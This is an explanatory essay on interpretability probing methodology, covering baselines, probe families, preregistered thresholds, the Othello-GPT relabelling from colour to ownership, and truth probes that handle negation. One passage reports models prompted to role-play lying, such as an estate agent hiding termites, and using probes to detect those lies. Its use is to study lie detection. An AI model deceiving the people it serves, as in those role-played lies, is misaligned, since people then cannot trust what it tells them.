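The researchers tried it with 100 copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model predicted whether a review was favourable far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. A good part-of-speech score in the other layers is therefore no evidence that the later layers computed anything. Those layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words before the first layer.

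A random network isn't always the most relevant alternative. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicts from a 70-billion-parameter model's activations whether its response will "derail", with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. It beats all 200 runs with shuffled labels from layer 16 onward. But prompts that lead to derailing also tend to be more ambiguous, and the probe might have been detecting that. So the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to a much smaller model that had never produced the responses, and it reached 0.72. Ambiguity could account for that much of the score, though probably not for the remaining 14 points. (The larger model may also read the same ambiguity in more detail, as they acknowledge.)

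This comes closest to what a redescription needs, because the alternative is another account of what the probe detects, not just noise. But ruling out one alternative leaves the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well, and that asking fewer questions of a network can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. Comparisons with random networks can't distinguish between perfectly aliased explanations, such as "dog" and "member of the dog family".

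### What the input gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises the idea of a baseline. The *floor* is the best score anyone could get from some simple part of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score from all of it. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and Garg reports how much of it a probe recovers:

share of headroom = (probe's *R*² − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

One application is to a study that probed the Llama-2 language models for the coordinates of named places. The spelling of a name reveals a good deal about where a place is, and short sequences of letters alone give an *R*² of 0.61 for places around the world. The published probes still recover 63–77% of the headroom above that. For places in New York City, however, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no good evidence of a city map inside the model. Probes for the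 age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a user do no better. They score 0.94–0.98, and a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation scores 0.92–0.98. (Garg's floors for truth probes range from chance to almost perfect, depending on the statements.)

A change in the score on new data can also mislead. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several imaginary studies, which required them to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's *R*² for an important intermediate quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about that quantity. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the change and 82% after it. A researcher who saw only the drop in *R*² might start looking for a better description,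 even though nothing was wrong with the label.

The method is particularly helpful when the label changes, because the floor and ceiling change too. Suppose a probe for "dog" scores 0.60 with a floor of 0.20, and a probe for "furry animal" scores 0.80 with a floor of 0.70, which is high because the colours in a picture are usually enough to predict the label. With a ceiling of 1 for both, the first probe recovers half of the gap between floor and ceiling and the second only a third, so the redescription raised the score by switching to a label that is easier to predict.

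A researcher who wants a particular answer can still choose a weak floor. Garg therefore recommends stating the label, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at probe scores, and reporting a series of increasingly demanding floors if there is no obvious one. The ceiling is also hard to estimate for real language models, so Garg mostly sets it to 1, which can make a probe look worse than it is.

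### Which probes to allow

When a linear probe fails, a researcher may keep the label and say that the network encodes the property *nonlinearly*. Sometimes this is true. Suppose an activation encodes two numbers, *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, found that a linear probe does no better than chance here (50.1%), but a quadratic probe, which can use the product *ab*, is always right. However, there are endless kinds of nonlinear probe, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that works.

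Lee and Kondor want a principled way to limit the choice of probes. They consider two language models that give identical outputs for every input. The models' final layers may use different coordinates, but because each model computes its outputs from that layer by a weighted sum, the coordinates can differ only by an *affine* transformation, such as a rotation, a stretch or a shift. A property that is accessible in one model should be equally accessible in the other, so the permitted family of probes should include each probe's equivalent in the new coordinates. They also require the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of the same finite set of functions. They prove that the only families meeting both conditions consist of all polynomials up to some degree. The first two such families are linear probes and quadratic probes.

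This rules out, for example, a quadratic probe that uses only the 50 most helpful products of coordinates. Such a probe can work well until someone rotates the coordinates. In Lee and Kondor's test, its *R*² then fell to −18.3, far worse than always guessing the average.

The researcher still has to choose the degree, and higher-degree probes are very flexible. A full quadratic probe on an activation of 768 numbers has 296,065 adjustable coefficients, enough to risk the overfitting that philosophers warn about. It helps to have a reason for the degree before seeing the scores. For example, whether a verb agrees with its subject depends on the product of their grammatical numbers (singular with singular, or plural with plural), which is a reason to use a quadratic probe. In one model, a restricted quadratic probe raised the AUROC for agreement from 0.755 to 0.955.

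The proof is also exact only for the final layer, as Lee and Kondor point out, and most probing is done on earlier layers. It doesn't restrict labels either, so a researcher limited to linear probes can still try as many descriptions as they like.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The remaining safeguard is to decide what would count as failure before the analysis. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for a full description of a tiny network that keeps track of nested brackets. The description had to reproduce the network's outputs and match its weights. It also had to predict the effects of altering single components and of removing them, each with a correlation above 0.99. McCann's reason is that a claim missing such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

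The description missed the first threshold, with an error 1.74 times the limit, and McCann reports this as a failure. It passed the other three trivially. McCann had built the description from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The original method of predicting the effects of altering components did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to agree with the measurements, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. McCann acknowledges this and treats these passes only as checks on the calculations. Even so, a fixed threshold gives little protection if the measurement can change.

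The same thresholds were more informative when McCann applied the description to separately trained networks, where the correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 were a clear failure. This led McCann to propose a new description, that the networks use much the same features in rotated coordinates, and to test it on nine copies of a larger model.

Writing the plan down publicly is called *preregistration*. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends it as a way to distinguish predictions from explanations that researchers think of after seeing the data, and notes that AI research venues don't require it. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of sparse-autoencoder features, did it anyway. It fixed its hypotheses, decision rule and threshold, and then found the reverse of what it had predicted. A plan can also change without becoming worthless. *Refusal Reads Only a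 Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) recorded each later change as a dated amendment before redoing the calculation.

Exact thresholds are often arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) accepts that some depend on the case and are hard to justify. It proposes minimum standards of practice, with an estimate of the uncertainty when researchers can't meet them. That is sensible for a whole field, but for a single claim even an arbitrary threshold is useful if it is set in advance, because nobody can have chosen it to suit the result.

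A researcher might write down in advance that "dog-like shape" must reach an AUROC of 0.90 on 200 new pictures, sorted by people who haven't seen the unit's responses. A result of 0.86 is then a failure, even if 0.85 would have seemed a reasonable threshold the next day. Passing the threshold doesn't show that the label was a good choice, since "furry" might have passed more easily. But if the researcher then tries "dog-like fur", that is clearly a second attempt, and it needs its own threshold and pictures. If two useless labels are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%.

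## Why did redefining the board labels work for Othello-GPT?

In 2023, researchers changed the labels for a linear probe on a network called Othello-GPT, and the probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%. That gain is too large to plausibly be luck. The original labels were the colours of the board game's pieces, which is how anyone watching a game would describe the board.

### Black, white and empty

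Two people play Othello on a board of 64 squares, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and the players take turns adding a disc of their own colour. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs, so a disc can change colour many times in one game.

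Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3". The model has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it was never given the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It wasn't just repeating games from its training, because the figure was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

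They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Someone who always guessed "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer for each kind of probe:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

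Training the network made linear probes only slightly more accurate but nonlinear probes much more accurate. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

They also altered activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.22 errors (illegal moves included or legal ones left out), compared with 2.23 when they altered nothing. The method worked even for boards that could not arise in a legal game. Edits based on the linear probes produced more errors than making no edits.

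So the colour labels had already passed some demanding tests. They fit poorly only when the probe was linear, and it was reasonable to attribute that to how the network encoded the board.

### Mine, yours and empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but changed the labels. It called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, even though its color hasn't changed.

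At the best layer, linear probes classified 75.0% of squares correctly with the colour labels and 99.6% with the ownership labels. A nonlinear probe for colour reached 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports similar linear-probe accuracies of 75.8% and 99.5% for another network of the same kind.

Easier labels don't seem to explain why the ownership probe worked better. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for a random network, but that baseline is too weak to help much, since always guessing "empty" gets 47%. Garg provides a better baseline, a classifier that uses only the list of moves to account for who placed each disc and when, ignoring flips. It gets 80% of squares right for colour and 81% for ownership, so the new labels are hardly any easier to predict. The linear colour probe does worse than this classifier, at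 74%, while the linear ownership probe closes 92% of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy.

### Colour as a product

The two sets of labels disagree only about what happens when the turn changes, but some simple arithmetic shows that this is enough to defeat a linear probe. For an occupied square, let *o* be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. If we also write black as +1 and white as −1, the colour *c* is the product of the two:

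*c* = *o* × *t*

| Turn | Owner | *o* | *t* | *c* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose that all four combinations are equally common. Then *o* and *t* are independent, and *o*, *t* and *c* each average zero. Since *o*² and *t*² are always 1,

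average of *c* × *o* = average of *o*² × *t* = average of *t* = 0

average of *c* × *t* = average of *o* × *t*² = average of *o* = 0

Colour therefore has no correlation with ownership and none with whose turn it is, although the two together determine it completely. It follows that colour has no correlation with any weighted sum of them either, so if an activation contains *o* and *t* but not their product, a linear probe for colour has nothing to work with. (Lee and Kondor's example of two numbers that are either equal or unequal has the same structure.)

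A linear probe can beat a coin toss even when the correlation is zero. If we plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, a line that cuts off one corner can classify three of the four correctly. But probes are usually fitted to give accurate probabilities, not to maximize the number of correct classifications, and the best fit here gives *o* and *t* weights of zero and predicts 50–50 every time.

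This accounts well for the score of the failed probe. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there, which a linear probe can read. Suppose that the probe gets all the empty squares right, which are 47% of the total, and guesses the colour of the rest. Its accuracy would be

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.735

The linear colour probes in the 2023 papers were about 75% accurate. Li and colleagues' best one reached 79.6%, perhaps because real games are not perfectly balanced, but that is still much closer to the accuracy expected from guessing than to the accuracy expected from a probe that can read the colours.

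A nonlinear probe doesn't have this problem, because

*c* = |*o* + *t*| − 1

A probe with one hidden layer can compute a square's colour from its ownership and whose turn it is, using two hidden units per square. The nonlinear probe of 2022 may therefore have extracted ownership and turn from the activation and computed the colour itself, which was Hewitt's worry about complicated probes.

### One player's turns at a time

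If black is always to move, *t* is always +1 and colour is the same as ownership, so a linear probe for "black" is also a linear probe for "mine". If white is always to move, colour is the opposite of ownership, so the same probe should work with its answers reversed. A probe fitted on both players' turns fails because the two halves of the data pull its weights in opposite directions.

This gives a way to tell several accounts of the network apart:

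| What the activations encode | Linear colour probe, all turns | Linear colour probe, black's turns only | The black-turn probe, used on white's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, linearly | Works | Works | Works |
| Ownership, linearly | Fails | Works | Works with black and white swapped |
| Colour, in some other nonlinear way | Fails | Probably fails | No firm prediction |

Neel Nanda found the pattern in the second row. He fitted one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game, and both were nearly perfect. The weights that separated black from white in one probe were nearly the negative of those in the other. The black-turn probe also worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, though less well in the corners.

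Because *t*² is 1, ownership is also the product of colour and turn, *o* = *c* × *t*. If the network had encoded colour linearly, a linear probe would have failed on the ownership labels instead.

### What Nanda predicted

Nanda found the new labels by examining single neurons, not by trying different labels until a probe worked. He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. One of them fired on black's turns in some games and on white's in others. It seemed to respond to three squares in a diagonal line when the first was empty, the second held an opponent's disc and the third held a disc belonging to the player to move. The first square is then a legal move, whichever colour that player has.

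From this he guessed that linear probes had failed because the relation between the network's states and colour reversed every turn, and he fitted the separate probes to test the guess. Their success counts as a prediction in Worrall's sense, because he had got the idea from a few neurons, not from the probes. The sign reversal also follows from the guess, although he seems to have looked for it only after fitting both probes.

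He did expect networks to represent features linearly, and the 2022 result counted against that view. Chris Olah, who also expected this, had apparently predicted that the nonlinear probe was working on top of some linear representation, without saying which. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the 2022 and the 2023 papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. The redescription therefore rescued a general hypothesis, which is what Lee, Canby and colleagues complain about in their survey. The evidence that this network tracks ownership is very strong, but it is weaker evidence for linear representation in general, because if ownership had failed too, a supporter of the hypothesis could have kept looking for another label.

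The reason for labelling discs by ownership rather than colour came mostly in hindsight. The network has to predict moves for both players, and the rules treat them alike, so swapping the colours of all the discs and whose turn it is leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that tracks ownership can therefore use one set of calculations for both players, while one that tracks colour would need a separate set for each or some way of switching between them. Hazineh and colleagues give a similar reason, and Nanda and colleagues describe the choice as "perfectly 'sensible'" in hindsight.

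Anyone could have worked this out before fitting a probe, though Schindler's account doesn't require that anyone did. But someone could also easily have argued that the model would track colour, since a disc keeps its colour until someone flips it, while its ownership label changes every turn, so colour would need fewer updates. That argument seems to fail because Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the model can't update a stored board from one move to the next as a person would. Without the probes, though, it would be hard to know which argument to trust.

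### Adding a direction

If the activations encode ownership linearly, adding a vector to them should change a disc's encoded owner. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added to the activation a multiple of the probe's weights for a label such as "mine" on a particular square. Across 1,000 test positions, this left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the change. The more complicated method from 2022 left 0.12 on the same test.

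The almost equal figures are expected, because at any given moment turning a black disc white is the same as changing its owner. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself favour either description. The comparison with linear edits based on colour is more informative. Those edits had made the predictions worse than no edit at all, whereas one direction per ownership label worked for both players' turns.

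*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later supported this result. It removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square and fitted a new probe to what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so the layer tested doesn't seem to contain a second linear copy of the board, though it could still contain a nonlinear one.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, redescribe the format again but keep the ownership labels. A set of linear probes needs 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee and colleagues instead fitted one list of numbers for each square and one for each label, along with a rule for combining them. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 58% as many adjustable numbers, and the original directions could be recovered from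 it. Edits based on either description left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, though the researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, which makes success easier. The newer description is more compact and shows how the directions are related, but so far it doesn't predict the network's moves any better.

### Late moves and flipped discs

The ownership labels fit less well towards the end of a game. If the network uses the board to work out legal moves, it should compute the board first. But from about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that an early layer already gave the right moves while the probes could not yet read the whole board correctly. This became more common as the game went on, and in some positions the probes could not read the whole board correctly at any layer. The right moves still appeared before the board when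 only 90% of the squares had to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

Late in the game, few empty squares are left and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may be good enough. The network might not produce an exact board for that reason, or it might have learned a simpler method because it can't reliably produce an exact board. Nanda and colleagues can't say which. They treat the late mismatches as inaccuracies in the network's board and don't propose another label to remove them.

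Studies differ on how much the board matters late in the game. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and suggest that the network may rely on "surface statistics" later. Nanda and colleagues edited positions after move 30 and still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The results may differ because Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues changed every layer and found that editing too few had little effect. The network may use both the board and something simpler.

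Hazineh and colleagues also trained single-layer networks. A linear probe could read ownership from their activations with about 90% accuracy, but editing the ownership information made no difference to the predicted moves. Ownership can therefore be the better label for what an activation contains even when the network doesn't use that information.

A linear probe could also tell which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, reached 97%. Knowing which discs were flipped would help to update the previous board, but the network can't do that move by move, and Nanda and colleagues call the finding "unexpected". Subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the direction seems to affect the predictions. However, a disc that has just been flipped always belongs to the player who has just moved. The "flipped" direction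 may therefore overlap with the one for "yours", so some of the effect could come from changing the disc's owner.

How the network works out the board state is also unclear. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) presents evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but doesn't rule out that it also uses a single general method. This evidence is compatible with the ownership labels, but saying "the network represents the board" may suggest a more unified process than there is.

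*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises earlier research for concentrating on small models like GPT-2. It reports on seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and looks for the layout of the board without giving the models any labelled boards. Its method matched moves to the right positions with up to 99% accuracy, which makes it less likely that learning the board is a quirk of one small network. But the layout is only where the squares lie, so these results don't show whether the models encode the discs by colour or by owner.

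### Was "colour" false?

If "represents" means only "carries information about", the first description was true, and Othello-GPT represents both colour and ownership. A disc's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probes show that the activations contain enough information to work it out.

When a black disc stays where it is and the turn passes, the activation changes sign along the direction that a linear probe picks out for that square. Interpreting the direction as ownership, meaning whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, is nearly always right, while interpreting it as colour would be right only on one player's turns. "Colour" is therefore the wrong label for that direction, though it is a reasonable label for something one can compute from the whole activation.

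Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". That is fair for distance, because either quantity can be calculated from the other. But converting ownership to colour also requires knowing whose turn it is. The two descriptions of the board therefore imply different results when the turn changes, and the alternate-turn probes tested which results occurred.

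They also say that their results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. The measurements do agree, since linear probes for colour failed again in 2023, but the results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that the representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way", because the nonlinearity disappeared with the new labels.

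## What do truth probes track if not simply truth?

Linear probes for colour failed on Othello-GPT because the relation between a disc's colour and the network's activations flips every turn. The word "not" caused a similar flip for truth probes.

A *truth probe* predicts, from a language model's activations, whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Language models often state falsehoods fluently, and a reliable truth probe might help people catch these falsehoods. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early version in 2023. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They fitted small neural networks to the activations for five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did fairly well on topics left out of training, which suggested that they tracked something general, but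 very few of the statements contained a "not".

### Adding "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B. On topics the probes weren't trained on, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

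| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56th | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The extra training included the original version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies, but it didn't help much. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not much beyond them. They withdrew the label "truth" but didn't say what the feature was.

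Accuracy well below 50% is a clue to what that feature might be. A probe that ignored "not" entirely would give a statement and its negation the same answer. Since the probe got 83% of the original facts right at the last layer, ignoring "not" would have given it about 17% on the negated ones. It actually got 41%, which is between 17% and the 50% expected from guessing, so adding "not" changed some of its answers, but not enough of them.

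### Two directions

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposes a redescription that would explain this, in which a probe fitted only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of two directions. True statements always lie on the same side of false ones along the general direction, *G*, but their side along the other direction, *P*, depends on whether they are affirmative or negated.

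Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The model for an activation *a* is

*a* ≈ *μ* + *τG* + *τpP*

where *μ* is the average activation for statements of that kind on that topic. The Spanish word "dos" means "two", which gives these four cases:

| Statement | *τ* | *p* | *τp* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
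| "Dos" means "enemy" | −1 | +1 | −1 | *μ* − *G* − *P* |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" | +1 | −1 | −1 | *μ*′ + *G* − *P* |
| "Dos" means "two" | +1 | +1 | +1 | *μ* + *G* + *P* |
| "Dos" does not mean "two" | −1 | −1 | +1 | *μ*′ − *G* + *P* |

Negating the first statement makes it true, so its position along *G* changes sign, while its position along *P* stays the same. In general, *τp* is the truth value of the statement without its "not". One could therefore read *P* as the direction for whether "dos" and "enemy" match, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it. Truth is the product of *τp* and *p*, as colour was a product in Othello-GPT, but unlike colour, truth also has its own linear direction.

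The model shows when a probe fitted on affirmative statements will fail. Among those statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(*G* + *P*), so a simple probe would use *G* + *P* as its weights. Among negated statements the same difference is 2(*G* − *P*). The gap between the scores of true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|²

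The probe ranks negated statements correctly if *G* is longer than *P* and backwards if *P* is longer. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from the 12th layer of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on six topics and holding out one topic at a time for testing. On the held-out topics, *G* separated true from false statements well whether or not they contained "not". *P* worked for affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong, as the model predicts.

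The harder tests used new kinds of sentence. On statements joined by "and" or "or", a classifier based on *G* was 75% accurate, compared with 70% for ordinary logistic regression (a standard linear probe) fitted on the same data. In another test, the model played roles such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites. Its replies were sorted by hand, leaving 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. The classifier got about 95% of these right, and logistic regression 79%. On new topics with familiar kinds of sentence, though, logistic regression did just as well (94.5% against 93.9%). The redescription was most useful where the test differed most from the training data, which is good evidence that it wasn't merely fitted to the old failures.

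Bürger and colleagues did have to repair their account for one result. They define polarity by grammar, so comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" are affirmative, and the true ones should separate from the false ones along *P* as well as *G*. They separate only along *G*. Bürger and colleagues conclude that the language model treats such comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated, which amounts to setting *p* to zero. That may be right, but it replaces a definition anyone can apply with one that depends on the activations. It also gives us no way to predict which other sentences will have no polarity.

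### The same flip, layer by layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated how much of the truth-related variance in the activations each direction explains. This share should be roughly proportional to the direction's squared length, so the formula above predicts the share at each layer.

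| Layer | Share for *P* | Share for *G* | Predicted ranking of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | Backwards |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Close to chance |
| 16 | Falling | Larger than *P* | Correct |

They also fitted probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost completely reversed true and false statements. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The two-direction model therefore accounts for both the failure in the earlier layers and the success in the middle ones, although Bürger and colleagues had based it on a single layer in the main part of their paper.

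Poulis and colleagues conclude, more critically, that the two-dimensional pattern belongs to a transitional stage in processing and isn't a universal property of truth directions, which seems fair. But their claim that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity" can't be quite right, because all affirmative statements have the same polarity, yet from layer 4 the probes separate the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. More likely, the early layers represent whether Paris and France go together, and later layers incorporate the "not". If so, the words "Paris, France" on their own should already score high along *P* in layer 7, which would be easy to check.

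Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the language models, not the probes, for the failures on negation. They fitted probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated statements from six topics. The probes ranked the negated statements better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. When they repeated the fitting on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes weren't producing the result by themselves.

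However, Bao and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and tested only one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues show that changing the layer alone can turn failure into success. The larger models may have represented truth better, or they may just have been further along in processing the "not" by the layer that Bao and colleagues picked.

### Wording, sums and lists of cities

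A truth probe might also succeed because true and false statements use different words. Garg checked this by using a text-only classifier as a baseline. It reached 97–99% accuracy on statements about which of two numbers is larger, so a high probe score on those statements is almost no evidence that the probe tracks truth.

Transfer from one subject to another is harder to attribute to wording. When Garg fitted the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish translations, it scored at chance (0.49), whereas the published probes had reached 0.97. A text classifier fitted on statements about cities, with and without "not", also scored at chance on negated translations (0.50), where the probes scored 0.96–0.99. In both cases, the probes track something other than the wording.

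Poulis and colleagues found similarly striking transfer with a probe fitted on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The false sums were off by no more than 10. At layer 25, the same probe ranked true statements about cities above false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, even though some statements were negated and others joined two claims with "and". Correct sums and true statements about cities have no obvious common feature other than being true.

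But the transfer has limits. A probe fitted on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some information about the answer, but in a different direction. Poulis and colleagues suspect that having to count causes the drop, because it appears as soon as the list has three cities. Instructions also changed the best direction, which became almost perpendicular to the old one when they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city and "Answer:" after it.

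These results count against a single "truth direction" that works everywhere in a model. They are compatible with the narrower claim that, at a given layer and with a given prompt, one direction separates true statements from false ones when the model can assess them in a step or two. Nobody proposed that claim before seeing the results, so it needs its own test on tasks researchers sorted by difficulty beforehand.

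### The city of Staakess

All the probes so far had only two labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added statements about invented things, which a model could not have learned to be either true or false, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They did the same for medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

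Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed the two-label probes to return no answer when neither label, or both, fitted well enough, but the probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. One of these probes, a version of the method from Bürger and colleagues, also transferred poorly between the three subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's new probe has three labels, "true", "false" and "neither", and uses every word in the statement, not just the last. It did better both within and across subjects.

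One of the two conclusions they draw from this probe is that the models encode a third signal, distinct from truth and falsehood. The evidence comes from statements with invented names, so the signal could simply be that a name is unfamiliar. A real village that rarely appears in the model's training data would make a better test, and they agree that their invented statements need further validation.

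The other conclusion is that truth and falsehood aren't opposites inside the models, because the direction for "true" doesn't point exactly away from the direction for "false". But some of this could come from adding the third label. Suppose that truth and falsehood *were* exact opposites, with average activations at *t* and −*t*, and that the invented statements lay at *n*, perpendicular to both. A simple probe for "true" would point from the average of the other two groups towards *t*, and likewise for "false". The cosine of the angle between the two probes, which is −1 for exact opposites, would be

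(|*n*|² − 9|*t*|²) ÷ (|*n*|² + 9|*t*|²)

If *n* is as long as *t*, this is −0.8, and if *n* is three times as long, it is 0. So the probes' directions can be far from opposite even if truth and falsehood lie on a single line. (The actual probes are more complicated than this, but the same problem applies.)

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation forwards or backwards along a probe's direction. They compared the effect on the probability of the right ending with the effect on a random ending. The standardised difference was 0.44 for their own probe, 0.41 for the method from Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for a simple probe based on the difference between averages. The general truth direction therefore influences what the models write, even though it classified the new statements badly.

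### Likelihood, coherence and plausibility

There are several properties that usually go along with truth and that a language model has more obvious reasons to encode. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, acknowledge that truth probes may track the likelihood of a statement or its coherence. (On simple facts the true answer is usually also the answer that a model has been trained to give, which makes yet another candidate.)

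Language models are trained to predict text, so **likelihood** is a natural candidate for what truth probes track. In the simplest version, the probe tracks which words tend to occur together. If so, "Paris is not in France" should score higher than "Paris is not in Australia". It does in the early layers and along *P*, but it scores lower along *G* and in later layers. So on new topics, the simplest version fits *P* well but not *G*.

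On a subtler version, the probe tracks the probability the model gives to the whole sentence, including any "not". A falsehood people often repeat should then score higher than a truth they rarely write down. Sturgeon and colleagues mention this likelihood account without testing it directly, but they report some indirect evidence against it. They wrote false statements that people once believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that people at the time would have rejected. The first kind presumably appears in more books, but its average probe score was −1.10, slightly below the second kind's −0.97. True statements that people already accepted at the time averaged +0.41.

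A probe that tracks **coherence**, or how well a statement fits with the rest of the text, should score the same statement differently in different contexts. According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues found that a premise placed before a statement can shift the probe's output. This result supports the coherence account, but an account on which the probe tracks truth *given the preceding text* makes the same prediction. One could test between the two accounts by putting a well-known truth after a passage that assumes it is false but gives no reason to doubt it.

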